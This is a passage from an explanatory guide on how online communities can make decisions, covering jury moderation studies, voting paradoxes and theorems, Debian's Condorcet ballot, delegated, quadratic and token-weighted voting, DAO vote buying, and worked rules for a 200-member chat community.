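The post stays up, even though a majority answered yes to each question. Legal theorists call this the *doctrinal paradox*. An explanation based on the first two columns would contradict the verdict. The community should therefore decide beforehand whether jurors vote on the verdict or on each question. Voting on the verdict is simpler, and each juror on the winning side can add a sentence explaining why. The post's author would learn that one juror didn't find it insulting and another didn't think it was about anyone, which is more useful than a made-up common reason.

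The community also needs a way to carry out the verdict. The Tribunal's software banned players automatically, so staff could not quietly ignore a jury. If a moderator may treat the verdict as advice, the moderator still makes the decision. As a compromise, the moderator could be allowed to delay a verdict for a stated reason, such as new evidence, and send the case to a second jury.

### Whether people accept a jury's ruling

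In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) asked 93 American Facebook users to judge decisions about nine real posts that divided opinion. Each person saw one decision attributed to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to an expert panel and one to a jury of users. The researchers chose at random whether the post stayed up, and told participants only afterwards that the decisions weren't real.

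Participants then rated the process on satisfaction with the outcome, trust, fairness, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority to decide. Their five answers added up to a score from 5 to 25. Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. The researchers had expected juries to score higher than expert panels.

The score depended more on whether people agreed with the outcome than on who decided. Each one-unit increase in agreement raised it by nearly 1.9 points, more than replacing a jury with experts did. The researchers found consistent results when they analysed the five questions separately, so the effect does not seem to come only from the question that asked directly about satisfaction with the outcome. When participants compared the four processes at the end, 51% named algorithms as the most impartial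 and 18% named juries, though 42% said groups can be more trustworthy or impartial than a single moderator.

In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to imagine disagreeing with a decision about whether a post was harmfully misleading, and then to rate the body that had made it. Each participant rated 20 bodies on a seven-point scale. The table gives the average ratings before any improvements. The expert panels and juries in the table have three members who don't discuss the case, and the ordinary jurors have taken no test.

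| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 4.2 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Professional journalists | 3.7 |
| Politically balanced jury | 3.6 |
| Nationally representative jury | 3.4 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.2 |
| Computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| Head of the company | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | 2.8 |

Increasing a jury of ordinary people from three members to 30 raised its rating, but going from 30 to 3,000 had no further benefit. Requiring jurors to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning also helped. Discussion raised the ratings of most bodies, by 0.16 points for the subject experts, but made almost no difference to a politically balanced jury of three untested people. A nationally representative jury of 30 people who passed the test and discussed the case scored 4.2, level with experts who didn't discuss it. The comparison slightly favours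 the jury, because it had discussion and more members than the expert panels, which always had three.

Republicans rated the best juries of ordinary people above the best expert panels, Democrats rated the expert panels higher, and independents rated the two about equally. All three groups preferred experts to a basic jury of three.

Both studies measured how people judged descriptions of processes on very large platforms. No participant served on a jury or had a post removed by people they knew. A community of 200 can't recruit 30 jurors each time someone reports a sarcastic remark. Its members may trust three people they know more than three anonymous Facebook users, or less if two of the three are the complainant's friends. Its experts may also be the moderators whose ruling the post's author is disputing.

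*Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation on the Polarization* (Micek and Solovey, 2024) tested juries in conditions closer to real use. For two weeks, participants read feeds of political posts moderated by either Reddit's appointed moderators or a jury of other participants. Jurors on both the left and the right found the system fair and were satisfied with its verdicts, although conservatives considered it a less legitimate use of a platform's power. Readers saw no significant difference between the two feeds. Since readers may not notice that a jury has replaced the moderators, a community that wants to know whether its juries are working should ask the people whose posts the juries removed.

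## Handling several options and unequal votes

A full vote or a jury can accept or reject one proposal, but many disputes have more than two possible outcomes. The chat community could allow Friday adverts in every channel, allow them only in a separate channel, or ban them. If its 200 members hold three yes-or-no votes, two incompatible options may both pass, or all three may fail. A member who votes yes to two options also can't show which one they prefer. Members can rank three options in six ways, even without ties, so the community needs a rule for choosing one winner from their rankings. May's theorem, which supports simple majority, doesn't provide such a rule because it covers only two options.

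### Majorities that go round in circles

The obvious solution is to compare the options two at a time by simple majority. It fails for these three voters.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Every channel | Separate channel | Ban |
| Ben | Separate channel | Ban | Every channel |
| Cleo | Ban | Every channel | Separate channel |

Ana and Cleo prefer every channel to a separate channel, Ana and Ben prefer a separate channel to a ban, and Ben and Cleo prefer a ban to every channel. Whichever option they choose, two of them would rather have another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses the same pattern of rankings to explain this "paradox of voting", which Condorcet published along with his jury theorem.

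When there is a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If the group first compares "every channel" with "separate channel", "every channel" wins but then loses to "ban". If it starts with "separate channel" against "ban", "separate channel" wins but then loses to "every channel", so in both cases the option that enters last wins.

Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, and 12 of them (5.6%) produce a cycle. If every ranking is equally likely, the figure rises to about 9% in large groups, though real opinions are rarely that random. An odd number of voters can't produce a cycle if they all place the options on the same line from strict to permissive, and like an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed that the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. Cleo's ranking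 doesn't fit this pattern, because she wants a ban but would rather see adverts everywhere than in one channel she could ignore.

### Three counts with three winners

Even without a cycle, the method of counting can decide the result. Suppose 90 members rank the options for adverts like this.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Every channel | Separate channel | Ban |
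| 30 | Ban | Separate channel | Every channel |
| 18 | Separate channel | Ban | Every channel |
| 6 | Separate channel | Every channel | Ban |

*Plurality* counts only first choices. Every channel wins with 36, ahead of the ban with 30 and the separate channel with 24.

*Instant runoff* eliminates the separate channel because it has the fewest first choices. Of its 24 supporters, 18 prefer the ban and 6 prefer every channel, so the ban wins by 48 to 42.

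Under a *Condorcet method*, like the one Python's developers used, the separate channel wins because it beats the "every channel" option by 54 to 36 and the ban by 60 to 30.

Plurality does worst here, since 48 of the 90 voters put its winner last. The choice between instant runoff and a Condorcet method is closer. Supporters of instant runoff can object that the Condorcet winner, the separate channel, is the first choice of barely a quarter of voters. That may matter when choosing a leader, who needs some enthusiastic followers, but for a rule that everybody has to live with, it is more useful to know that no majority prefers a different one. A community that uses a Condorcet method must also specify what happens if there is a cycle.

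### Debian's ballot

Debian's developers have such a rule. They may rank options equally, and any they leave out count as tied for last place. The count under the current Debian constitution works as follows:

1. Remove any option that too few voters rank above "None of the above", or that doesn't beat it by the required majority.
2. Compare the remaining options in pairs. If one beats all the others, it wins.
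3. If the leading options form a cycle, ignore the weakest defeat, meaning the one with the fewest votes on the winning side. Repeat until an option is left that no other beats.
4. If several are left, the person with the casting vote chooses between them.

Suppose A beats B by 60 to 30, B beats C by 55 to 35, and C beats A by 50 to 40. C's win over A is the weakest, so it doesn't count and A wins.

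A "none of the above" option on the ballot separates options that voters merely like less from ones they find unacceptable. In a vote on a code of conduct, Debian developers chose between letting the project leader update the code and requiring a vote of all developers for each update. The second version won by 141 to 128. But both beat the default option, "further discussion", by 228 to 53 and 205 to 72, so separate yes-or-no votes would have adopted two conflicting versions. In a leadership election, voters can use the default option to reject a sole candidate. If it wins, they hold the election again.

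Voters can also use the default to block options they oppose. Raphaël Hertzog, a Debian developer, complained about a colleague who had ranked further discussion second. Such a ballot means "My option or none", he wrote in *About the “condorcet” votes* (2006). Suppose an eight-member committee is split evenly between A and B, and the chair's casting vote favours A. If B's four supporters rank the default, "None of the above", ahead of A, then A only ties with the default and drops out. B then wins, and the chair never gets to use the casting vote. If A's supporters also rank the default ahead of B, both options drop out and the committee decides nothing.

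### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Debian's method isn't perfect, but neither is any replacement. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when a finite group ranks three or more options, no rule for combining the rankings meets all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Social ordering.* The result ranks all the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle.
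- *Weak Pareto.* If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group's ranking puts it higher.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- *Non-dictatorship.* Nobody is a dictator.

A *dictator* here is a person whose strict preference between any two options always becomes the group's, whatever rankings the others submit. The person need not hold office or behave badly. If a program produces the group's ranking by copying Ana's ballot, Ana is a dictator even if she joined yesterday and doesn't know about the program. A founder who only breaks ties is not a dictator, and neither is a member who has always been on the winning side, as long as the others could have outvoted them.

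Comparing pairs by majority fails the social ordering condition because it can produce a cycle. Plurality fails independence. Suppose the 18 members who rank the separate channel first and the ban second swap those two. No member has changed how they rank the ban against the every-channel option, but the ban now beats it by 48 first choices to 36.

Some theorists, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea. Others think Arrow's conditions are too demanding. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that the independence condition is unjustifiably strong and that a modified version removes the impossibility. His solution is the Borda count, which with three options gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Under this method, the separate channel would win with 114 points, against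 78 for each of the other options. The independence condition does ignore useful information, since it treats someone who ranks two options next to each other the same as someone who ranks them first and last.

A small community doesn't need to settle this argument. It rarely needs a full ranking of its options, only a winner, and the theorem doesn't show that bad cases are common. In practice, the theorem matters because adding or removing an option can change which of the others wins, so anyone who can put options on the ballot has power over the result. In Debian, any developer with enough sponsors can add an option. Everyone then normally has at least a week to respond, though the discussion can't run past its maximum length, usually three weeks.

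### When it pays to misreport a ranking

Members may also rank options dishonestly. Under instant runoff, honest rankings give the 36 supporters of "every channel" a ban, their last choice. If seven of them put the separate channel first instead, first choices become 31 for the separate channel, 30 for the ban and 29 for "every channel". "Every channel" drops out and the separate channel beats the ban by 60 to 30, so the seven get their second choice instead of their last.

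Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that any rule for ranked ballots that meets three conditions either has a dictator or sometimes lets a voter get a result they like better by submitting a false ranking. A dictator is a voter whose favourite among the options that can win always wins. The conditions are that voters may submit any ranking without ties, the rule picks a single winner without using chance, and at least three options can win.

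Gibbard's version of the theorem also covers ballots that aren't rankings, such as the stars that Python's developers give to candidates, so replacing rankings with scores doesn't prevent tactical voting. Limiting the choice to two options can help, because under simple majority nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. Even then, a quorum can give opponents of a proposal a reason not to vote, since their votes could help it reach the quorum.

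The theorem doesn't apply to *random dictatorship*, because it uses chance. Each member names a favourite, and the software draws one ballot at random and adopts the option on it. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the member who cast it gets the option they named, so nobody has a reason to lie. With the 90 ballots above, the "every channel" option wins 40% of the time, the ban 33% and the separate channel 27%. The separate channel has the smallest chance even though it would beat either rival in a direct vote. Another strategy-proof lottery draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. It picks the separate channel two-thirds of the time, but it can pass over an option that everybody ranks first if the draw leaves that option out.

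Random dictatorship suits repeated, low-stakes choices, such as picking the film for a weekly viewing. A group with 27% of the members gets the film it wants about one week in four. Few people would accept this method for choosing a moderator.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that an opportunity for strategic voting exists in some situation, but members may not notice it. The seven strategists had to know how 83 other people would vote, to within a few ballots. Hiding the running tally, as LambdaMOO did, makes the other votes much harder to predict. In a group of ten friends who have discussed the question for a week, everyone may know enough to vote strategically.

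### How a 64% threshold can prevent cycles

A community can also avoid cycles by requiring a larger majority for each change. With three options, any threshold above two-thirds prevents them. In a cycle, each voter can belong to at most two of the three winning majorities, so the majorities can't all contain more than two-thirds of the voters.

The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed in 1988 that about 64% is enough for any number of options, if members' preferences meet two conditions. They treated each option as a point in a space whose dimensions might be the number of adverts and the strictness of enforcement. The first condition is that each member has a favourite point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The second is that members' favourites have a concave density, which means roughly that they are spread over one continuous region and thin out towards its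 edges without forming separate clusters.

Under these conditions, an option that beats another with more than 64% of the vote is always closer to the average of everyone's favourites. Each successful change brings the community nearer to that average, so a series of changes can't lead back to where it started. The exact limit is 1 − 1/*e*, or 63.2%, where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718…

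A 64% threshold may not prevent cycles when these conditions aren't met. It doesn't stop Ana, Ben and Cleo's cycle, because each majority has 67% of the vote. Three people can't form a smooth spread of opinion, and a community divided into hostile factions may not either.

Like any supermajority, this one protects the existing rule. With the 90 ballots above, a separate channel could replace a ban, because 67% of voters prefer it, but not adverts in every channel, because only 60% do.

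### Shares of votes and shares of power

A community can also depart from a simple vote by giving some members more votes than others. The number of votes a member holds can be a poor guide to their power. Suppose three members hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The member with 1 vote has as much power as the member with 49, because each can pass a proposal only with the support of the member with 50.

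| Members voting yes | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 alone | 50 | Fails |
| 49 and 1 | 50 | Fails |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Passes |
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Passes |
| All three | 100 | Passes |

The largest holder can block any proposal but needs the support of either other member to pass one. The members with 49 votes and 1 vote therefore have equal power. The *Banzhaf index* measures power by counting how often a member is critical, meaning that a passing set would fail without them. The largest holder is critical in all three passing sets and the other two are critical in one each, so the index gives them 60%, 20% and 20% of the power.

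Small changes to the threshold or the votes can greatly change who has power. If the threshold rises to 52, the member with one vote can never change the result. If the member with 49 votes instead gives one to the largest holder, that holder becomes a dictator. A community that plans to give out unequal votes should list which groups of members can pass a proposal before it agrees on the numbers.

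### Delegated voting in the Pirate Party

In *delegated* or "liquid" voting, everyone starts with one vote and can either cast it or give it to someone else, who can pass it on. If Ana delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Cleo, Cleo casts three votes. Ana can take hers back at any time. The software has to detect loops, such as the one that would form if Cleo then delegated to Ana.

Germany's Pirate Party used a program called LiquidFeedback, which let members delegate their vote on everything, on one policy area or on a single issue. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals between 2010 and 2013. Most voters received no delegations, while 38 held more than 100 at some point. Delegations became more unequally distributed over time.

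Delegations changed fewer results than this suggests. When the researchers removed them from the count, 84.9% of the results stayed the same. On average, powerful delegates reversed the result in only about a third of the votes where they could have, and they agreed with the majority of other voters more often than ordinary members did.

Kling and colleagues call this a responsible use of power. They attribute it, plausibly, to members choosing their own delegates, votes being public, and delegates knowing they could lose delegations at any moment. But delegates' votes didn't closely match those of the members who chose them. Before a delegation, the two had voted the same way 61% of the time, compared with 51% for any two members. As members gained experience, the share of proposals they approved in their own votes fell from 80% to below 50%, but it stayed near 70% when votes cast by delegates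 were included. Because many proposals needed two-thirds approval, delegates helped more of them pass.

Restraint also depends on who holds the power, and the researchers warn that it may not last. Many members stopped using the platform during a dispute over whether such powerful delegates were democratic. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) points out that a balanced distribution of votes is still desirable even when delegates behave well, and proposes that voters name several acceptable delegates so that software can spread the votes more evenly. A small community could get some of the same benefit by letting delegations expire after six months, since many large holdings consist of votes their owners have forgotten.

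### Paying more for each extra vote

*Quadratic voting* lets members show how much they care about each proposal. Each member receives a budget of credits, and casting *v* votes on one proposal uses *v*² credits. One vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and ten use 100. With 100 credits for the month, Ana could cast eight votes against adverts (64 credits) and six for a new moderator (36 credits), or five votes on each of four proposals.

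The rising price discourages members from spending everything on one proposal. Ana's eighth vote against adverts costs 15 credits, enough to buy three votes on another proposal with six credits left over. She should stop buying votes when the next one is no longer worth its price, so someone who cares twice as much will buy about twice as many. If every vote cost one credit, she would spend all 100 on the proposal that mattered most to her.

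Suppose 60 members mildly favour adverts and spend one credit each for one vote, while 10 members hate the idea and spend 64 credits each for eight votes. The proposal loses by 80 votes to 60, although it would have won by 60 to 10 if each member had one vote. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the ten really care so much or just have nothing else to spend their credits on that month.

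The weakness of quadratic voting is that it rewards people for splitting one budget between several identities. With 100 credits in one account, Ana can cast ten votes on a proposal. If she splits the credits evenly between four accounts, she can cast five votes from each, or 20 in total. If she splits them between 100 accounts, she can cast 100. Duplicate accounts also distort equal voting, but only because each one brings a new vote, whereas under quadratic voting an extra account helps even if it brings no new credits.

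This matters most where people get credits by holding tokens or paying money. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) describes quadratic voting as an attempt to dilute the influence of "whales", the largest holders, but a whale who can freely open accounts avoids the dilution. Two real people can also cheat by trading votes. If Ana and Ben each buy eight votes on a proposal Ana cares about, they spend 128 credits in total, while Ana would need 256 to cast all 16 votes herself.

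### Votes that anyone can buy

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) usually give members one vote for each token they hold. Their rules run as programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Many DAOs control large sums of money, and anyone can buy tokens, often anonymously.

Few token holders vote, and a handful of people cast most of the votes. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 of these organisations. In the median one, votes on recent proposals represented 4.3% of all tokens. Holders can delegate their votes, as in the Pirate Party. The largest delegate held a median of 42% of the delegated votes, and the top ten held 98%. Delegates could reach the quorum in 38 organisations, and in 24 of those the largest delegate could do so alone. In 11 others, the quorum was higher than the total number of delegated votes.

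A delegate whose votes meet the quorum can still be outvoted. The figures also show what large delegates could do, but not whether they act together. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites research in which project insiders had enough votes to decide the outcome alone in 7.54% of 872 DAOs, and notes that people who could change results rarely do.

Some of the concentration comes from rules meant to protect the vote. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 of 48 large DAOs require holders to register their tokens before voting. In 32 of those, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. Fifteen DAOs also make voters lock up their tokens for a time, which keeps out short-term buyers but also discourages small holders.

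When votes come with tokens that people can buy, the votes can be bought too. In April 2025, someone paid about $10,000 for the use of 19.3 million votes in Arbitrum, a DAO that runs a blockchain network, and cast them for a candidate for an oversight committee. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reported that the tokens behind those votes were worth more than $6.5 million, so the buyer paid about 0.15% of what the tokens would have cost.

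The seller was LobbyFi, a vote marketplace. Colebrander and Nave explain in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* that token holders delegate their votes to LobbyFi in return for income, and LobbyFi sells the whole block separately for each proposal. The candidate finished in the top five of 12 but did not win one of the three seats. Major proposals at Arbitrum attract nearly 200 million votes, so a block of 19.3 million seldom decides them, but it could easily decide a close election with more seats.

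Arbitrum's delegates disagreed about what to do. In the forum thread *DAO Discussion*, several argued that a ban would only hide the trade, whereas LobbyFi showed publicly what it was selling. Another proposal was to cap the votes a holder could give any one candidate, but a buyer could get around the cap by splitting votes between accounts, as under quadratic voting. AGV, Arbitrum's gaming fund, proposed a second vote to confirm any council member who would have lost without purchased votes. This is fairer than a ban to candidates who didn't ask for the votes, but it works only if someone can identify which votes were for sale.

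Bought votes have sometimes been on the winning side. According to Colebrander and Nave, two organisations that had lost about $21 million in a hack offered members of Tribe DAO roughly 10 cents per token to support repaying the victims. Tribe DAO had cancelled the repayment in an earlier vote, but approved it in September 2022. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) report in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that an attacker acquired enough votes in Synthetify to transfer its treasury to themselves.

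### Whether votes should be equal

One argument for unequal votes is that some people know more. Suppose three jurors judge a case independently, and one is right 90% of the time while the others are right 60% of the time. With equal votes, the majority is right 79% of the time, so the group would do better to follow the expert alone. The most accurate rule gives each juror a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is how often they are right. Under this rule, six of the weaker jurors would all have to agree to outweigh the expert.

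It is hard to tell who the experts are, and on questions of taste there is no expertise to find. A community that has tested its jurors on old cases has some evidence of who judges well. Most communities use seniority or activity instead, but a member's 10,000 posts may reflect free time rather than expertise.

People with more at stake also have a claim to more influence. Moderators who must check adverts every Friday have a better claim than members who haven't logged in for a year, and an investor who would lose money from a bad decision has a reason to think carefully. But tokens measure wealth more reliably than they measure stake. A person who rents votes for one proposal gets the influence without the risk, so a vote market like LobbyFi's removes the main justification for counting tokens.

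The best argument for quadratic voting is that it accounts for how strongly people feel. When votes count equally, 60 people with a slight preference can impose serious harm on ten others. Consensus also protects those ten by letting them object, but it gives the same protection to someone who objects out of spite. Under quadratic voting, people have to use up more of their credits to object strongly.

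One objection to all three arguments is that equal votes are easier to defend to the people who lose. Someone who loses by 60 to 30 knows that more people disagreed with them, but someone who loses because an opponent's vote counted ten times may reasonably ask who chose that weight. Unequal weights are also hard to reverse. If 20 veterans in the chat community receive ten votes each, their 200 votes can defeat any proposal to take the extra votes away, even if all 180 other members, with one vote each, support it.

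A community of 200 should therefore keep votes equal when it changes its rules or chooses who holds power. It can safely try delegation or credits on smaller questions, such as which events to run, as long as members decide by an equal vote whether to continue.

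## Matching procedures to decisions and combining them

A community can elect its moderators by a vote of all members and still let them remove posts without a vote. In its January 2026 guide, CommunityRule recommends matching the process to the importance of the decision, because making everyone vote on daily operations paralyses a group and letting one person change its core values destroys trust. The guide suggests do-ocracy for administrative tasks and a supermajority for strategic choices.

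Sorting decisions into light and heavy works at the extremes, but many decisions are light in one way and heavy in another. Removing a sarcastic post hardly affects most of the chat community's 200 members, yet it may be urgent and it matters a great deal to the author. It is more useful to ask how often a decision comes up, how urgent it is, whether it can be reversed, whether it has a right answer and whom it affects, because each of these points to a different setting.

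### Five questions about a decision

*How often the decision arises* limits how many people can take part. If all 200 members voted on every reported post, they would together spend nearly 1,700 hours a month, but voting on three rule changes a year would take them 50 hours in total.

*Urgency* limits how long the procedure can take, and *reversibility* determines whether the community should be careful before acting or can correct mistakes afterwards. When a decision is both urgent and hard to undo, a community can often split it into a quick step and a more careful one. If someone posts another member's home address, a moderator can hide the post immediately, and a jury can decide later whether to ban the person who posted it.

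If there is a *right answer*, a few people who study the evidence will usually do better than a crowd that doesn't. If there is no right answer, the people affected, or a fair sample of them, should decide. A smaller group can also decide, depending on *whom it affects*. If only 12 members use the #chess channel, those 12 can choose its name. But people with a personal stake in a dispute shouldn't judge it, however strongly it affects them.

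Buchanan and Tullock's test, which weighs the harm of being outvoted against the effort of deciding, can then settle close calls. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for software that runs buildings, applies the test separately to each class of decision and uses the worst-case harm and effort instead of the expected ones where the odds are unknown. Planning for the worst case is too cautious for naming channels, but it makes sense for the power to delete the whole archive. An administrator will probably never misuse that power, but doing so could destroy ten years of conversations in a minute.

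### A set of rules for the 200 members

The four decisions get quite different answers.

| Question | Rename the channel | Remove the post | Appoint the moderator | Allow Friday adverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often? | Monthly | 100 times a month | Twice a year | Three rule changes a year |
| Urgent? | No | Often | Rarely | No |
| Easy to undo? | Yes | Partly | No, without a fixed term | With some effort |
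| Right answer? | No | In clear cases | Partly | Mostly not |
| Who is affected? | Everyone, slightly | Mainly author and target | Everyone | Everyone |

These answers suggest the following settings.

| Part | Rename the channel | Remove the post | Appoint the moderator | Allow Friday adverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders | Any moderator | One moderator; seven random members on appeal | All members | All members |
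| Input collected | Public notice, then objections | Ruling with a reason; jurors' private votes | Secret yes or no | Yes or no |
| Passing rule | Fewer than three members object | Moderator rules for removal; four jurors uphold it | 60% of yes and no votes, and at least 24 yes votes | Two-thirds of yes and no votes, and at least 40 yes votes |
| Time limit | Two days | One day to rule, a week to appeal, two days for the jury | A week of questions, a week of voting | A week of discussion, a week of voting |
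| Default outcome | New name takes effect | No ruling: post stays. No appeal: removal stands. No verdict: post returns | Nobody gets the role | Old rule stays |
| Execution | Moderator changes the name | Moderator hides or restores the post | Administrator assigns the role for one year | Administrator edits the rules |

A bad *channel name* takes seconds to change, so silence can count as consent, and three objections trigger a simple-majority vote. The alternative is the three-member jury from the earlier examples, which stops moderators from following their own taste. But a jury uses three people's time on every name, including those nobody minds, and it often decides against the majority when opinion is fairly evenly split.

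A single moderator decides what to do with each reported post because there are too many reports for a group to judge. The community could instead require a jury before any removal, which would protect authors better but leave real abuse in place for days. Requiring a jury suits a community that gets two reports a month.

Choosing a *moderator* affects who holds power, so every member gets an equal vote. The one-year term makes a poor choice easier to undo, which is a reason to set the threshold below Wikipedia's 70%. The existing moderators probably know best who handles reports well, so they could publish their opinion of each nominee before the vote. If they made the appointment themselves, they could keep their critics off the team for years.

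The *advertising rule* gets the highest threshold so that members can rely on it for a while. A plausible alternative is a simple majority for a three-month trial, followed by a two-thirds vote to make the change permanent. The trial is better if members mainly disagree about what will happen, such as whether adverts will attract spammers, because it lets them find out. The week of discussion matters in either case. Harvard Law School's *Knowing and Navigating Decision Rules* points out that a majority has little incentive to consult the minority, so the group may miss information that only the minority has.

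### Three ways to join two procedures

The post-removal rule combines two procedures. Schneider and colleagues propose building all community governance this way, from modules that take the output of other modules as input. Two bodies can decide a yes-or-no proposal together in three basic ways: both must approve it, either can approve it alone, or one acts unless the other objects in time.

Suppose the moderators approve 70% of proposals and an elected board would approve 60%, independently of the moderators. The table shows how many proposals pass if the board always answers in time, and if it does so only half the time.

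| Combination | Board always answers | Board answers half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 42% | 21% |
| Either may approve | 88% | 79% |
| Moderators act unless the board objects | 42% | 56% |

If the board doesn't respond, a proposal fails under a rule that requires the board's approval and passes under a rule that only lets the board object. The two rules otherwise give the same result, but among volunteers this difference can matter more than who decides. In practice the two bodies will often agree, which raises the first figure in each column and lowers the second.

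*Both must approve* suits actions that could do lasting damage, such as deleting the archive or spending the community's savings. Wang and colleagues report that some people who tried Pika wanted a version of it for voting, in which representatives of different user groups would all have to take part.

*Either may approve* suits cases where delay is worse than a mistake, such as locking the server during a spam attack. However, a member who is refused can ask another moderator. If five moderators would each independently grant a request 30% of the time, a member who is willing to ask all five has an 83% chance of getting it. A community can prevent this by making the first refusal final unless the member appeals.

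*One acts unless another objects* suits frequent decisions that are easy to undo. Another Pika participant wanted to let members post in an announcements channel without asking and have software delete any message that got more than five thumbs-down. The number and timing of objections need as much thought as any other threshold. Six objectors are easy to find in a community of 200, and a message may do harm before the sixth logs in.

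A leader who can override consensus could fit any of these patterns. If the leader would approve 70% of proposals and the group reaches consensus on half, then 85% pass when the leader can push proposals through, but only 35% when the leader can just block them. A leader who can block proposals can also stall them by never replying. A better rule lets the group's decision take effect unless the leader overrules it within, say, three days and gives a reason.

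Stages can also narrow a list of options. Zhang and colleagues built a multistage caucus as one of their governance models to demonstrate PolicyKit. In a typical caucus, candidates who fall below a minimum in the first round drop out, and their supporters may join another candidate. Suppose 90 members choose a moderator with a 15% minimum, and the first count is 40 for Dana, 30 for Eli, 12 for Farid and 8 for Gwen. Farid and Gwen drop out because they have fewer than the required 14 votes. If 16 of their supporters join Eli and 4 join Dana, Eli wins by 46 to 44.

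Unlike an instant runoff, a caucus lets people see the first count and talk before they choose again, so Gwen's supporters could keep Farid in contention by joining him. But a caucus requires a second round of voting, and if three of Eli's supporters don't come back for it, Dana wins.

### What an appeal changes

Suppose a jury is right 80% of the time, whether or not a post breaks the rule. A single jury wrongly removes 20% of acceptable posts and rightly removes 80% of rule-breaking ones. If a second, independent jury must agree before a post comes down, wrongful removals fall to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, but rightful removals also fall, to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The table shows the number of mistakes in 100 acceptable posts and 100 rule-breaking ones.

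| Removal requires | Acceptable posts removed | Rule-breaking posts removed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jury | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Both of two juries | 4 | 64 | 40 |
| Either of two juries | 36 | 96 | 40 |
| Two of three juries | 10 | 90 | 21 |
| Both of two juries, half their errors shared | 11 | 71 | 40 |

Requiring a second jury to agree leads to fewer wrongful removals here but more wrongly kept posts. It doesn't reduce the total number of mistakes, so it is worthwhile only if the community thinks wrongful removals are worse. Adding a third jury to settle disagreements does reduce the total, and the community would need it in only 32% of cases.

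The last row shows how *shared bias* weakens the protection an appeal gives. Both juries still err 20% of the time, but half of those errors come from posts that mislead both juries, such as a joke that only the author's friends understand. The second jury repeats those errors, so wrongful removals fall only to 11%. If the juries shared all their errors, the appeal would change nothing. A community can make the second review more independent by drawing all new jurors, letting the author add missing messages to the file and hiding the first jury's vote count from the second jury.

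Unlike in this calculation, only some authors appeal in practice. Suppose a moderator who is also right 80% of the time removes 20 acceptable posts and 80 rule-breaking ones, and misses another 20 rule-breaking posts. Half of the wronged authors appeal, but only a quarter of the others do. A jury that is right 80% of the time then restores 8 of the 10 acceptable posts and wrongly restores 4 of the 20 rule-breaking ones. That leaves 12 wrongful removals and 24 rule-breaking posts still up, or 36 mistakes instead of 40. Appeals improve accuracy because authors know something about their own cases. This advantage disappears if the rule-breakers are more persistent.

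The same figures show why the appeal jury in the community's rules needs only four votes of seven to uphold a removal, when a jury deciding from scratch might need five. Appealed posts are twice as likely to break the rule as not, so the odds of a violation start at 2 to 1. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a 4–3 vote to remove raises the odds to 3 to 1. This exceeds the 2 to 1 needed by a community that thinks a wrongful removal is twice as bad as a wrongly kept post. If only three jurors vote to remove, the odds fall to 1.3 to 1, so the community should restore the post. Jurors should judge the post itself and not defer to the moderator, or they will count the moderator's opinion twice.

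### Rules for changing the rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, distinguished everyday decisions and ordinary rules from the constitutional level, which settles who makes the rules and how. In the chat community, removing a post is an everyday decision, allowing Friday adverts changes an ordinary rule, and lowering the two-thirds threshold is a constitutional change. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (2019) argues that an online institution is meaningfully participatory only if all its members have some way to act at the constitutional level. Members who win every ordinary vote still don't govern the community if only the founder can propose a new voting rule.

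Changing a decision rule should be at least as hard as passing a proposal under it. Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2021), in a poster for their paper *How to Amend a Constitution?*, give an example in which proposals need two-thirds of the vote but a simple majority can change that threshold. Three-fifths of the voters support a proposal but can't pass it, so they lower the threshold to three-fifths and then pass it.

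Something similar happened in California, where school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote but a ballot proposition needed only half. In 2000, Proposition 39 passed with 53.4% of the vote and lowered the threshold for bonds to 55% (Barbera and Jackson, *Choosing How to Choose*, 2004). In the United States Senate, the "nuclear option" let a simple majority get around a rule that formally takes two-thirds to change.

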